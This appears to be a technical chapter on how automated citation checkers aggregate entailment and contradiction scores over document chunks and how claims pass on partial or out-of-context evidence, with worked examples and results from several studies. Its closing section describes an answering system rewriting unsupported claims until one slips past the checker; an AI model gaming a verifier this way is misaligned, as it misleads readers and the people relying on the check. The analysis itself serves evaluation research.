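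| 15 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 92.6% | 47.7% |
| 25 | 78.8% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o accepted a larger share of supported claims on both datasets when given 15 chunks instead of 5, perhaps because the smaller set often lacked the evidence. On news, however, every increase also led it to accept more unsupported claims. It may have mistaken more passages on related subjects for support. A higher k therefore doesn't guarantee a better checker, even when cost is no concern.

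The search can also rank passages that repeat the claim above passages that qualify it in different words. Suppose the trial report gives the interim figure in three places and the checker retrieves three chunks. The three passages with "40%" and "relapses" could all be retrieved, leaving out the final analysis, which might be worded only as "the primary endpoint was not met". The entailment model would then receive three passages in favor of the claim and none against it. This risk is inferred from how similarity search ranks text, and its frequency in real citations would have to be measured.

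SCALE's search for evidence can go wrong in the same way. To show a reviewer the sentence behind a verdict, SCALE splits the document in two, keeps the half that scores higher against the claim, and repeats until one sentence is left. For the trial report's 450 sentences, that takes about 18 calls instead of 450. In Lattimer and colleagues' test on television scripts, the largest version tested found the right line 47% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that scored every line. But if the first half of the trial report scores higher because of the interim figure, the search discards the final analysis at the first step, and the reviewer sees only a sentence that appears to confirm the claim.

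Explicitly asking for contrary evidence should help. Metropolitansky and Larson prompt a language model to select every sentence that strongly implies the claim is true or false. When they replaced this step with similarity search, balanced accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.4% at best on books, and from 85.8% to 82.8% at best on news. They did not test how much of the difference came from asking for both kinds of evidence. Having a language model read every sentence also uses most of the compute that retrieval would save. It would take less compute to run a second search for likely qualifications, such as "final analysis" or "not confirmed", and to include the document's conclusions whatever their rank.

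Skipping retrieval is usually simpler when a claim cites a single document and the entailment model is small. Scoring all 40 windows of the trial report costs less than a tenth of a cent at the 2024 rates above, and it ensures that the chunk with the final analysis at least reaches the model. Retrieval is more useful when a claim cites a collection of documents or when the model is expensive to run.

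## Combining chunk scores into one verdict

A checker that scores a document in chunks needs a rule to combine the scores into one number, which it can compare with its threshold to reach a verdict. For example, splitting the trial report into 400-token windows that overlap by 100 tokens gives 40 entailment scores for each claim.

### Max, mean and the rules in between

The table applies four rules to two invented sets of 40 scores, s₁ to s₄₀. In the first set, one chunk supports the claim and scores 0.95, while the other 39 score 0.02 each. In the second, no chunk supports the claim, but ten chunks on related topics score 0.45 each and the other 30 score 0.02 each.

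| Rule | Formula | One supporting chunk | Ten loosely related chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | highest of s₁ … s₄₀ | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s₄₀) / 40 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| Mean of the top k, with k = 5 | (sum of the 5 highest) / 5 | 0.206 | 0.450 |
| Rank-weighted average, with λ = ½ | (s₁ + λs₂ + λ²s₃ + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …) | 0.485 | 0.450 |

In the last rule, s₁ is the score of the chunk that a search step ranked closest to the claim, s₂ is the score of the next closest, and so on. The figures are for the case where the search ranked the relevant chunks first.

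Max is the only rule under which the supported claim clears a threshold of 0.5. The mean gives the unsupported claim three times the score of the supported one, so no threshold could separate them correctly. The mean also falls as the document gets longer, from 0.113 with one supporting chunk in ten to 0.043 with one in 40. For the mean to reach 0.5 in the trial report, 21 of the 40 chunks would have to support the claim, and hardly any cited fact appears that often. A mean makes more sense for a claim about the document as a whole, such as its main subject.

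Averaging the top k scores stops a single stray score from deciding the verdict, but the evidence then has to appear in several chunks. With k = 5 and a threshold of 0.5, three chunks have to support the claim. A trial report may well give its main result three times, in the abstract, the results and the conclusions, but it probably describes a dosing detail only once. Metropolitansky and Larson tried values of k up to 5 for books and up to 15 for news when they ran AlignScore. With k = 15, about eight chunks have to support the claim. That is plausible for the news collection, where many articles may report the same event, but not for a single cited paper.

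The rank-weighted average comes from Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022), who built CsFEVER, a Czech version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Their checker retrieves up to 20 passages for a claim, combines adjacent results into groups that fit the model's 512-token limit, and gives each group half the weight of the one before. The first group therefore counts about as much as all the others together, so the score depends heavily on how the search ranks the passages. If the supporting chunk in the table had ranked third instead of first, the score would have dropped from 0.485 to 0.136.

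The formula that Ullrich and colleagues printed divides by the number of groups, while the one in the table divides by the sum of the weights. This does no harm if the checker picks the label with the highest total, since the divisor is the same for all three labels. But it causes a problem with a fixed threshold, because ten groups that all score 1.0 would get a combined score of roughly 0.2.

With the better of two search methods on the English FEVER data, retrieving 20 passages instead of one lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 65.4%. The larger set contained the right evidence far more often, though, so the score rose from 33.8% to 49.2% under a stricter measure, which accepts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the search also found the evidence for it. Some of that evidence probably ranked too low to affect the verdict, since the fifth group already has only a sixteenth of the first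 group's weight.

### A learned rule

A developer can also train the rule. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, checked summaries of news articles by scoring each summary sentence against every sentence of the article. Their simpler method, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score. They were concerned that this made the result too sensitive to extreme scores, some of which are just errors by the entailment model. Their second method, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole distribution. It sorts the scores into 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, counts the scores in each bin, and computes

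score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀h₅₀,

where h is the count in a bin and w is a learned weight. In the example with one supporting chunk, the 39 scores of 0.02 go into the second bin and the 0.95 goes into the 48th, so the result is 39w₂ + w₄₈. Training has to find only 50 numbers, and 10,000 pairs of articles and summaries were enough. A program had generated the false summaries by altering true ones.

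On six datasets of summaries, SummaC-Conv reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS. SummaC-Conv's learned rule did 8 points better than SummaC-ZS on one dataset and almost 6 points worse on another. One of the six datasets comes from the same project as the training data, and without it the average gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.7.

The learned weights may not carry over to long sources, because the bins hold counts. Articles in one of the test sets averaged 33 sentences, while the trial report has 450. Most of these would score near zero, so the lowest bins would hold more than ten times as many scores as they do for a typical news article and could outweigh all the others. Replacing counts with shares would fix this, but it would have the same weakness as the mean, since one supporting sentence would make up only 0.2% of the total. A developer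 who wants a learned rule for long documents should train it on documents of similar length.

### Combining over the answer

Max, mean and the learned rule combine scores over the chunks of the source. An answer or summary with several sentences needs a second step, which combines the results over those sentences, and developers often describe both steps as "aggregation". An example from Laban and colleagues has a source of four sentences and a summary of three:

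| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The first step takes the highest score in each column and correctly gives the third summary sentence a low score, 0.04. SummaC-ZS then averages the three results to get 0.67, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5 although a third of it has no basis in the source. Using the lowest result instead of the average would have failed the summary.

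Schuster and colleagues compared the two options for the second step, calling the average "soft" and the minimum "hard". The minimum did better on four of the same six datasets, but its overall advantage was only 0.2 points. The small difference may reflect how people labeled the summaries. In one of the datasets, for example, the labels also penalize omissions, which neither option can detect.

A citation checker should usually skip the second step and give each claim its own verdict, because an editor needs to know which citation failed. An average over the whole answer can serve as a summary statistic, but it doesn't show whether the source supports an individual claim. If the checker has split a claim into parts, though, it should combine their scores by taking the minimum, because the source has to support every part. If "the drug cut relapses by 40%" scores 0.90, "the trial lasted two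 years" scores 0.90 and "patients tolerated the drug well" scores 0.05, their average of 0.62 would wrongly pass a claim that combined all three.

### How wrong passes grow with the number of chunks

Max works well when one passage settles the matter, but it gives the model a new opportunity to make a mistake with every chunk. Suppose that no chunk supports the claim, and that each of n chunks has a probability r of wrongly scoring above the threshold. If these errors are independent, the probability that at least one chunk does so, and the claim passes, is

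1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 1% and 40 chunks, this comes to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. A model that is wrong about one unrelated chunk in a hundred would therefore pass a third of all unsupported claims. To hold the total at 1%, the rate per chunk has to be

1 − 0.99^(1/40) ≈ 0.025%,

or one error in 4,000 chunks. The table repeats the calculation for different ways of cutting the trial report.

| How the trial report is cut | Chunks | Wrong passes if r is 1% | r needed for 1% wrong passes |
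| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens, no overlap | 12 | 11% | 0.084% |
| 400 tokens, no overlap | 30 | 26% | 0.034% |
| 400 tokens, overlapping by 100 | 40 | 33% | 0.025% |
| 100 words | 90 | 60% | 0.011% |
| Single sentences | 450 | 99% | 0.002% |

In practice r would differ from row to row, because a model's error rate depends on the length of the premise. But r is unlikely to fall by a factor of 38 between 1,000-token chunks and single sentences, as it would have to for the total to stay constant.

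In practice, the errors are not independent. Neighboring windows share a quarter of their text, so a misleading sentence can raise both their scores. Errors also cluster by claim. A vague claim such as "the treatment had an effect" may seem to follow from dozens of chunks, while a claim with an unusual name or number produces almost no false matches. Suppose one in ten unsupported claims accounts for all the errors, with a 10% chance of an error in each chunk. The average per chunk is still 1%, but only 9.9% of unsupported claims pass, instead of the 33% that would pass if errors were independent. With an average rate of 1% over 40 chunks, the share of unsupported claims that pass can range from 1%, if all the errors fall on the same claims, to 40%, if no claim has more than one error.

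Clustering makes the simple formula too pessimistic, but developers tend to underestimate r. Measuring r by pairing claims with random passages gives a figure that is too low, because a passage about football seldom seems to support a claim about relapses, while the chunks of a cited document are nearly all on the claim's subject. The trial report is full of sentences about the drug, the patients and percentage changes, and any of them might resemble the claim closely enough for a small model to wrongly score it as support.

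Retrieval gives an unsupported claim fewer chances to pass by mistake, because fewer chunks are checked. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, checks each claim against only the five highest-ranked chunks. If an unsupported claim has a 1% chance of passing on each chunk (r = 1%), it would have a 4.9% chance of passing on at least one of the five. The real figure is probably higher, since the search selects chunks that resemble the claim.

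The closest available evidence on how the share of unsupported claims that pass changes with document length is indirect. Lattimer and colleagues measured ROC AUC, where guessing would give 50, on television scripts averaging 309 lines of dialogue. Their own checker, SCALE, scored 76.1, while SummaC-Conv scored 50.9 and SENTLI 42.2. The simpler SummaC-ZS averaged 81.4 on the *TRUE* benchmark, which contains mostly short texts.

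We would expect this pattern if having many scores obscured the real evidence. SENTLI takes the highest of several hundred sentence scores, and with that many, even an unsupported claim is likely to get a high one. SCALE also takes the maximum, but over only about 12 chunks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the number of chunks. SCALE uses a different model, and a single line of dialogue often makes little sense without the lines around it, which would hurt the sentence-based methods at any document length. AUC also combines both kinds of error. The dataset has only 58 sentences labeled inconsistent, so SENTLI's 42.2 is not clearly different from guessing.

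### Using contradiction scores

All the rules so far use only the entailment score. If the interim passage of the trial report scores 0.9 for entailment, the 40% claim passes even when the final analysis scores 0.8 for contradiction.

On short documents, ignoring contradiction scores makes little difference to accuracy. Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv with three entailment models, and adding contradiction scores to entailment scores changed balanced accuracy by −0.4, +0.4 and +1.0 points. These were news articles and their summaries, where a false sentence usually lacks support as well as being contradicted, so the two scores carry much the same information. The 40% claim is different because one part of the document supports it and another undermines it.

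Schuster and colleagues designed SENTLI to handle such conflicts. It scores every sentence of the document and keeps the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. If neither exceeds 0.5, the verdict is "neutral". Otherwise, the verdict is the label with the higher score.

In an example from Schuster and colleagues' contract data, the claim is that confidential information includes only technical information. The contract contradicts this by defining confidential information as information "of whatever form". That definition had the highest contradiction score of any sentence, while the highest entailment score belonged to an unrelated fragment, "You the subject-matter expert". The two scores aren't reported, but a rule that used only entailment would have had to base its verdict on that fragment.

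In another of their tests, contradiction scores were far more useful than entailment scores. They altered one sentence in the English introduction to a Wikipedia article and used translated introductions from ten other languages to find it. Ranking the sentences by contradiction put the altered one first 68% of the time, against 17% for random ranking. Ranking them by lack of entailment did worse than chance. An altered sentence keeps most of its original facts, which the other introductions still support.

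Picking the higher of two maxima can give the wrong verdict when a later sentence overrides an earlier one, because the model scores the two sentences separately. In the trial report, the interim result might score 0.9 for entailment and the final analysis only 0.6 for contradiction, since "did not confirm the interim result" does not mention 40%. SENTLI would then pass the claim.

### Scoring the strongest passages together

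SENTLI therefore has an optional second step. It takes the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores, joins them into a new premise, and runs the same model again. It does this twice, once with each group first, and averages the results so that the order of the groups doesn't matter.

This step can put the trial report's interim and final analyses in one short premise. With K = 5, the new premise has ten sentences, or about 270 tokens, which fits easily into a 512-token window. A similarity search would tend to miss the final analysis, but this step includes it as long as it is among the five most contradictory of the report's 450 sentences.

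The second step helped considerably on the long contracts in ContractNLI. The table shows results for SENTLI without training on contracts, with separate F1 scores for claims that the contract entails and claims that it contradicts.

| Method | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest sentence per label | .573 | .257 | .415 |
| Re-scored, K = 1 | .659 | .363 | .511 |
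| Re-scored, K = 5 | .652 | .404 | .528 |

Most of the improvement is in recognizing contradictions, the label that matters for the 40% claim. Re-scoring requires two model calls in addition to one call per sentence. For comparison, always choosing the most common label gives an average of .256, and a similar model trained on the contracts reached .601. After SENTLI had been trained on contracts, re-scoring made almost no difference with K = 1 (.637 to .639) and lowered the average to .619 with K = 5. Re-scoring therefore seems most useful for a model that has not been trained on the type of document it is checking, as is normal for a citation checker.

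Re-scoring did not help on DocNLI. Scoring each sentence and taking the highest score had already raised F1 on short claims with long premises from 0.21 with truncation to as much as 0.41. Schuster and colleagues suggest that re-scoring may not have helped because the dataset's labels distinguish only "entailed" from "not entailed". Its false claims also come from small alterations to true summaries, so a document may seldom contain one passage that supports the claim and another that contradicts it.

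Some checkers skip the first round of scoring and just join the retrieved chunks. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a set of checks for language-model output, originally used the highest score of any chunk. When it switched to scoring all the retrieved chunks as one premise, wrong rejections fell from 11% to 6% on questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. No other setting in that checker had as much influence. Joining the chunks works only when they fit within the input limit, whereas SENTLI's second step can work with a source of any length.

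A third design treats the combined chunk verdict as provisional. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) labels each chunk as entailing the claim, contradicting it or containing too little information, and merges the labels by a fixed order of priority. It then checks the claim against the full context before giving a final verdict, because "too little information" from every chunk means only that no chunk is sufficient alone. This last step needs a model that can process the whole context, so a small entailment model could not perform it on the trial report.

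### HallDetect

A recent checker subtracts one maximum from the other. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe HallDetect, which uses a language model to split a response into claims and a DeBERTa entailment model to check them. The score for each claim is

highest entailment score of any chunk − highest contradiction score of any chunk.

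A claim's best entailment score and best contradiction score can come from different chunks. In the paper's illustrative example, a source describes a mayor's support for a rail extension, and a summary states that she opposed it. The best entailment score is 0.18 and the best contradiction score is 0.86, so the claim gets 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68.

HallDetect combines the scores of a response's claims by taking their geometric mean and subtracting it from 1. It flags the response if the result is 0.5 or more, or if any claim scores zero or less. A response with a single claim therefore passes only if entailment exceeds contradiction by more than 0.5. The 40% claim, with an entailment score of 0.9, would fail if any chunk reached 0.4 for contradiction, and the chunk containing the final analysis might well do so.

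The cutoff at zero makes the rule unstable for claims that the source never mentions. Their entailment and contradiction scores are both low, so the difference is close to zero and may be positive or negative. If a response has nine well-supported claims at 0.89 and one unmentioned claim at −0.01, HallDetect flags the response. If the unmentioned claim scores +0.01 instead, the final figure is 0.43 and the response passes. A citation checker can avoid this by judging each claim separately.

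Taking the highest contradiction score leads to more wrong rejections as documents get longer, just as taking the highest entailment score leads to more wrong acceptances, because every additional chunk is another chance for a false contradiction. In the trial report, a sentence about a 15% fall in relapses among older patients could be misclassified as contradicting a claim about all patients. Oukelmoun and colleagues mention that false contradictions can also occur when chunking separates pronouns from the names they refer to.

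HallDetect raises many false alarms. On news summaries, it caught between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on the language model that extracted the claims, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. On summaries of dialogue, nearly four in five flagged summaries were faithful. Its developers intended it to err in this direction because they consider a missed error worse than a false alarm. They did not test the subtraction or the chunking separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

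HallDetect keeps the number of chances low by limiting the number of chunks. It divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences and scores the claim against each group, which makes at most 31 chunks however long the document is. This works for the news articles in the main test, which have 700 to 800 words, so a sixteenth is about 60 tokens. In the trial report, a sixteenth is 750 tokens and the larger chunks range from 1,500 to 12,000, so all 31 chunks would exceed a 512-token limit.

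The paper's only information about such chunks is an entry in its settings table, "truncation enabled", which gives no limit. If the limit is 512 tokens and the claim has 30, the model reads the first 479 tokens of each chunk. The larger chunks begin at nearly the same points as some of the smallest ones, so after truncation they add little new text. The 31 chunks then have about 16 distinct openings, which together cover about two thirds of the report. The model reads the final analysis only if it falls within the first 479 tokens of a chunk. If there is no limit, the model receives inputs far longer than its training pairs.

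For long sources, the number of pieces HallDetect uses should grow with the length of the document. Adding a sixth level with 32 pieces would reduce the smallest chunks of the trial report to 375 tokens, short enough for the model to process in full. It would also roughly double the number of chunks, to 63, creating more chances for a false contradiction.

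## When a claim passes on partial evidence or a passage out of context

Each extra chunk increases the risk that an entailment model will pass a claim by mistake, but a checker can also pass a claim wrongly when the model scores every chunk correctly. The interim analysis in the trial report does entail the 40% claim, so even a more accurate model would give that chunk a high score.

### Five routes to a wrong pass

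A later passage may correct an earlier one, as in the trial report, or limit it. Suppose page 3 of a staff handbook allows employees to work from home on any day, and page 40 limits this to those who have finished probation. The claim "all employees may work from home on any day" passes when checked against page 3 alone. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of how language models judge mixed evidence, takes the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" from a fact-checking dataset. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The general claim might pass on a chunk that contains only the qualification.

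Writers also describe views they later reject. A review article might begin a section with "Critics of the vaccine make three arguments", describe the arguments for a page, and then rebut them. If a chunk starts just after that sentence, the arguments look like the author's own statements, and the model correctly finds that the chunk entails them. A small model may wrongly find entailment even when the chunk includes the attribution. For example, "Many posts claimed that the vaccine causes infertility" contains every word of the claim that the vaccine causes infertility, but does not entail it.

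Sometimes the missing text changes what the passage is about. A table row might list 12 relapses on the drug and 20 on placebo, under a heading that limits the table to patients who completed every visit. If the heading falls in the previous chunk, the row seems to support a claim about all patients. A definition much further away can also change the meaning, for instance if the report defines "relapse" as one that led to a hospital stay. Names can also become ambiguous without their context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", it could pass on a page about John Miller, who designs buildings.

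One chunk may support nearly all of a compound claim. *WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite, includes a sentence stating that a Montreal airport bus replaced a shuttle "that was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise". The cited article confirms the replacement and names the company, but it contains nothing about private operation. The word "privately" therefore leaves the claim only partly supported, while the rest of the claim raises the entailment score.

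Splitting the claim into sub-claims should expose that word, but a sub-claim can lose the detail that identifies its subject. Suppose the claim is "the Hull plant cut accidents by a third and hired 200 people", but in the company report Hull cut accidents and the Leeds plant did the hiring. If the splitting step produces "the plant cut accidents by a third" and "the plant hired 200 people", each sub-claim passes on a different chunk. Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. *Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on detecting half-truths, reproduces a political advertisement claiming that Florida's governor, Rick Scott, cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it half-true and questioned whether the two kinds of cut were causally connected. A checker that tests "Scott cut education" and "Scott cut corporate taxes" separately never tests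 whether he made the first cut to pay for the second.

### Why max aggregation cannot register the missing context

Under max aggregation, adding a chunk to a document can raise the claim's score or leave it the same, but it cannot lower it.

For a human reader, one added sentence can remove the support for a claim. Suppose two versions of the trial report are identical except that the shorter one ends before the final analysis. A reader might accept the 40% claim from the shorter version but would reject it from the longer one. The longer version's max score is still at least as high, so any threshold that passes the claim on the shorter version also passes it on the longer one. Overlapping windows help only when the correction is close enough to the original statement to fall in the same window.

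Adding text also cannot lower the score when a checker splits the claim into sub-claims, takes the highest chunk score for each, and then takes the lowest of those scores. Each sub-claim's highest score can come from a different chunk. The table gives invented scores for the two plants.

| | "The plant cut accidents by a third" | "The plant hired 200 people" | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
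| Chunk about Hull | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chunk about Leeds | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Higher of the two | 0.95 | 0.93 | |

Taking the highest score for each sub-claim and then the lower of the two gives 0.93, which passes. Taking the lower score within each chunk and then the highest of those gives 0.04, which fails. The second order requires one chunk to support the whole claim, and it never gives a higher score than the first. A developer could use it as a stricter test, but it would also reject true claims whose evidence is spread across several chunks.

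The contradiction scores in SENTLI and HallDetect let other text count against a claim, but they don't help when a chunk is missing a heading or definition that qualifies it. For example, a heading that limits a table to patients who completed every visit doesn't contradict a claim about relapses, so the chunk containing it would score low on both entailment and contradiction.

### Partial support in WiCE

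WiCE is the best dataset for studying partial support because its faulty claims were written by Wikipedia's editors rather than produced by a program that alters true sentences. Kamoi and colleagues retrieved the cited pages and had GPT-3 split each Wikipedia sentence into sub-claims, three on average. Crowd workers read the page and labeled each sub-claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. They also marked the sentences that provided the evidence and, for partial support, the words that lacked evidence. Five people judged each claim in the development and test sets, and three judged each claim in the training set. A whole claim counts as supported only if all its sub-claims are. The team's slide presentation lists 1,967 claims and 5,377 sub-claims, with about 1,600 tokens of evidence per claim.

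| Label (development set) | Claims | Sub-claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Partially supported | 54.7% | 18.2% |
| Not supported | 12.3% | 25.9% |

More than half of the claims have partial support. The unsupported part of a partially supported sub-claim is usually small, averaging 3.3 of 13 tokens.

These percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers kept only 16.3% of the claims they started with. They dropped sentences that GPT-3 could not split or that it split into more than six parts, and then dropped every claim for which an existing checker accepted all the sub-claims. The checker, a RoBERTa-large model trained on DocNLI, scored 256-token chunks and accepted a sub-claim if any chunk entailed it. This filter was meant to remove obviously true claims, but it also removed any unsupported claim that the checker wrongly passed, so WiCE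 lacks some of the errors that a developer would want to study.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) provide a less filtered estimate in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*. They examined cited sentences in the main text of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies, using only sources that anyone can open online. In the development set, 26.5% of the sub-claims had no support in their cited sources. GPT-4o-mini labeled the sub-claims. In an earlier pilot on 160 claims, it agreed with three of the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another, but their own agreement was only moderate, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

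Kamoi and colleagues also tested checkers that use max aggregation. The strongest one not trained on WiCE was T5-3B, trained on the ANLI dataset. The table shows its results on whole claims in the test set. The last two columns aren't in the paper. They are estimates based on its accuracy and F1 figures, assuming that a third of the test claims are supported.

| Premise and training | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Other claims wrongly passed |
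| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences, ANLI | 41.9% | 81% | 77% |
| 256-token chunks, ANLI | 75.1% | 68% | 21% |
| 256-token chunks, ANLI and WiCE | 79.1% | 82% | 22% |

When the checker compared claims against chunks, it passed about one in five of those that lacked full support. Further training on WiCE made it accept many more of the supported claims but did not reduce how many it passed wrongly. When it compared claims against single sentences, it passed most of them, whether or not they were fully supported. This is partly because the researchers chose each threshold to maximize F1, and a weak model gets a better F1 by accepting nearly everything.

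Poor evidence retrieval explains only some of these errors. When given ideal evidence in place of its own selection, the model's accuracy rose to 84.4%, while people reached 92.0% on a sample of 50 claims. The model still had trouble detecting when a small part of a claim was missing from the evidence.

Splitting a claim into sub-claims makes an unsupported part easier to notice, as long as one of the sub-claims includes it. In a manual check, 7.7% of the claims had lost some information when GPT-3 split them, and a checker cannot reject a detail that no sub-claim contains. Kamoi and colleagues combined the sub-claim scores using the harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05 give about 0.14. They preferred it to the minimum, which they found too sensitive to a single error by the model or the splitting step.

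### CoVer's test for quoted rumours

A separate check on the evidence for a claim that passes could catch cases where the author reports a view without endorsing it. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a system for verifying claims on social media, where one piece of evidence often repeats a rumour that another debunks.

CoVer takes a claim and up to ten pieces of evidence. A language model, GPT-4o, labels each piece as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It also rates each piece from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, whether the names, dates, places and numbers match, how reliable the source seems, and how much factual content it has. Text that only reports that a claim exists should get a low rating for content. The average of the four ratings is the piece's weight. CoVer adds up the weights of the supporting pieces and of the refuting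 pieces, picks the side with the higher total, and treats a tie as a refutation. GPT-4o then compares the stronger evidence on that side with the claim.

If the verdict is "supported", one more check follows. GPT-4o has to decide whether the supporting evidence validates the central point of the claim directly and independently. It rejects the support if the evidence

- only quotes a claim or rumour,
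- is a headline or the part of a fact-check that introduces the claim,
- concerns a different person or thing, time or scope, or
- is on the same subject but doesn't state the fact.

This list covers three of the routes above: the quoted view, the wrong subject and some of the missing limits.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues removed the check to measure its contribution. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 68.5% on a task of choosing between conflicting notes that users of the social network X had written about a post, and from 93.4% to 88.5% on FEVER. It fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points on four other test sets and did not fall on another. Because the researchers removed the whole check, they didn't measure the effect of the test for quoted rumours alone.

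This kind of caution can also lead a system to reject supported claims. On posts with conflicting notes, CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, but rejecting every post would have scored 81.5%, because that share was labelled "refuted". Together with the balanced accuracy of 64.5%, these figures imply that CoVer rejected almost 99% of the refuted posts but accepted only about 30% of the supported ones. The wrong rejections reflect the whole system, including the rule for ties, and not just the final check.

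CoVer's evidence consists of separate notes and articles, which are easier to judge than a chunk from the middle of a document. If the words "Critics of the vaccine make three arguments" fall outside the chunk, nothing in the final check's input shows that the passage is a quotation. A citation checker that uses this test should therefore include the section heading and the paragraphs before and after the passage.

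### How much verdicts change with context

The most direct way to measure how often this happens would be to take claims that a checker accepted based on one passage, recheck them against the whole cited document, and count the verdicts that change. The studies in this section each vary something else, so they give only indirect estimates.

Metropolitansky and Larson added context to the claim instead of the source. They used four methods to extract claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. For each claim that lacked some context, GPT-4o wrote a second version that included as much of the missing context as possible. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" came from a sentence about his remarks on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the fuller version names the podcast and its subject. The researchers then searched the web separately for each version and had GPT-4o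 judge whether the results supported it.

| Outcome | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Short version passed, fuller version failed | 6.5–8.2% |
| Both passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the fuller one | 7.0–9.8% |
| Short version failed, fuller version passed | 4.4–5.9% |

The ranges cover the four extraction methods and two search engines. The case of the two Millers belongs in the middle row, where the verdict is right but the page is about someone else. A citation checker should count that as a wrong pass, because the cited page doesn't support the claim. Adding the first two rows for each combination of method and search engine shows that 14% to 17% of claims passed on evidence too weak for their full meaning. Some fuller versions of claims may have failed only because the search found nothing on such a specific statement, so part of the first row could be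 wrong rejections.

Judges also sometimes pick a side when the contrary passage is already in front of them. Xu tested language models as judges on 150 real-world claims that annotators of the AVeriTeC dataset had labeled as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples of it and forbade the judges to pick a side in such cases. A panel of three judges still picked a side on 18.7% of the claims, and four judges working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. Some of these answers were "refutes", so not all of them wrongly passed a claim. Xu also did not have the labels independently confirmed.

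Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers were reliable enough to use identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side. So putting the interim and final analyses into one premise lets the judge compare them, which max aggregation prevents, but the judge may detect the conflict and still return "supported". A checker could ask about conflicting passages as a separate question and withhold a pass if the judge finds any.

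The third test shows how badly checking statements one at a time can fail when each is true but the story they form is false. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, divided each into events, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o-mini write them up as a story in the new order. In one example, Mike's violence leads Amy to leave him, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it appears to provoke the violence, even though each statement is still true to the source.

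| Checker | ROC AUC (guessing = 50) |
| --- | --- |
| FActScore, which checks single facts | 50.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading both whole texts | 64.2 |

The checkers that test sentences or facts one at a time did little better than guessing, as expected from their design. Checkers that read the whole text did slightly better, but their advantage shrank when the shuffling was slight. To address this, Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as each fact. It beat the existing fact-by-fact methods by over 8%. They used passages of about 260 words, so the results apply more to a cited paragraph than to a cited sentence. However, a single sentence can contain the same error if it uses "after", "because" or "led to".

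Research on misleading messages supports the same conclusion, though it does not measure citations. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on posts that combine text and images, and found them less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when the answer depends on omitted information or displaced context. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes news detectors that look for what an article leaves out, and proposes one that writes out the missing fact and compares it with the article. A citation checker has an easier task because the omitted text is usually in the cited document.

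Metropolitansky and Larson's tracing method, VeriTrail, restores some of the missing context before it gives a verdict. The sentences its language model selects as evidence may be ambiguous on their own, so when they come from the original source text, VeriTrail supplies the entire passage containing each one. The passage usually includes nearby headings and the text needed to interpret pronouns. A definition 30 pages earlier would still be missing unless the model had also selected it as evidence.

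### Systems tuned to the checker's score

All these errors matter more when the answering system selects or adjusts its text to pass the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 20% of unsupported claims. If the system writes four versions of such a claim and keeps any that passes, and the errors are independent, the claim gets through 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. The 20% error rate then understates how often such claims reach readers. The inflated recall scores in ALCE were a milder case of the same problem.

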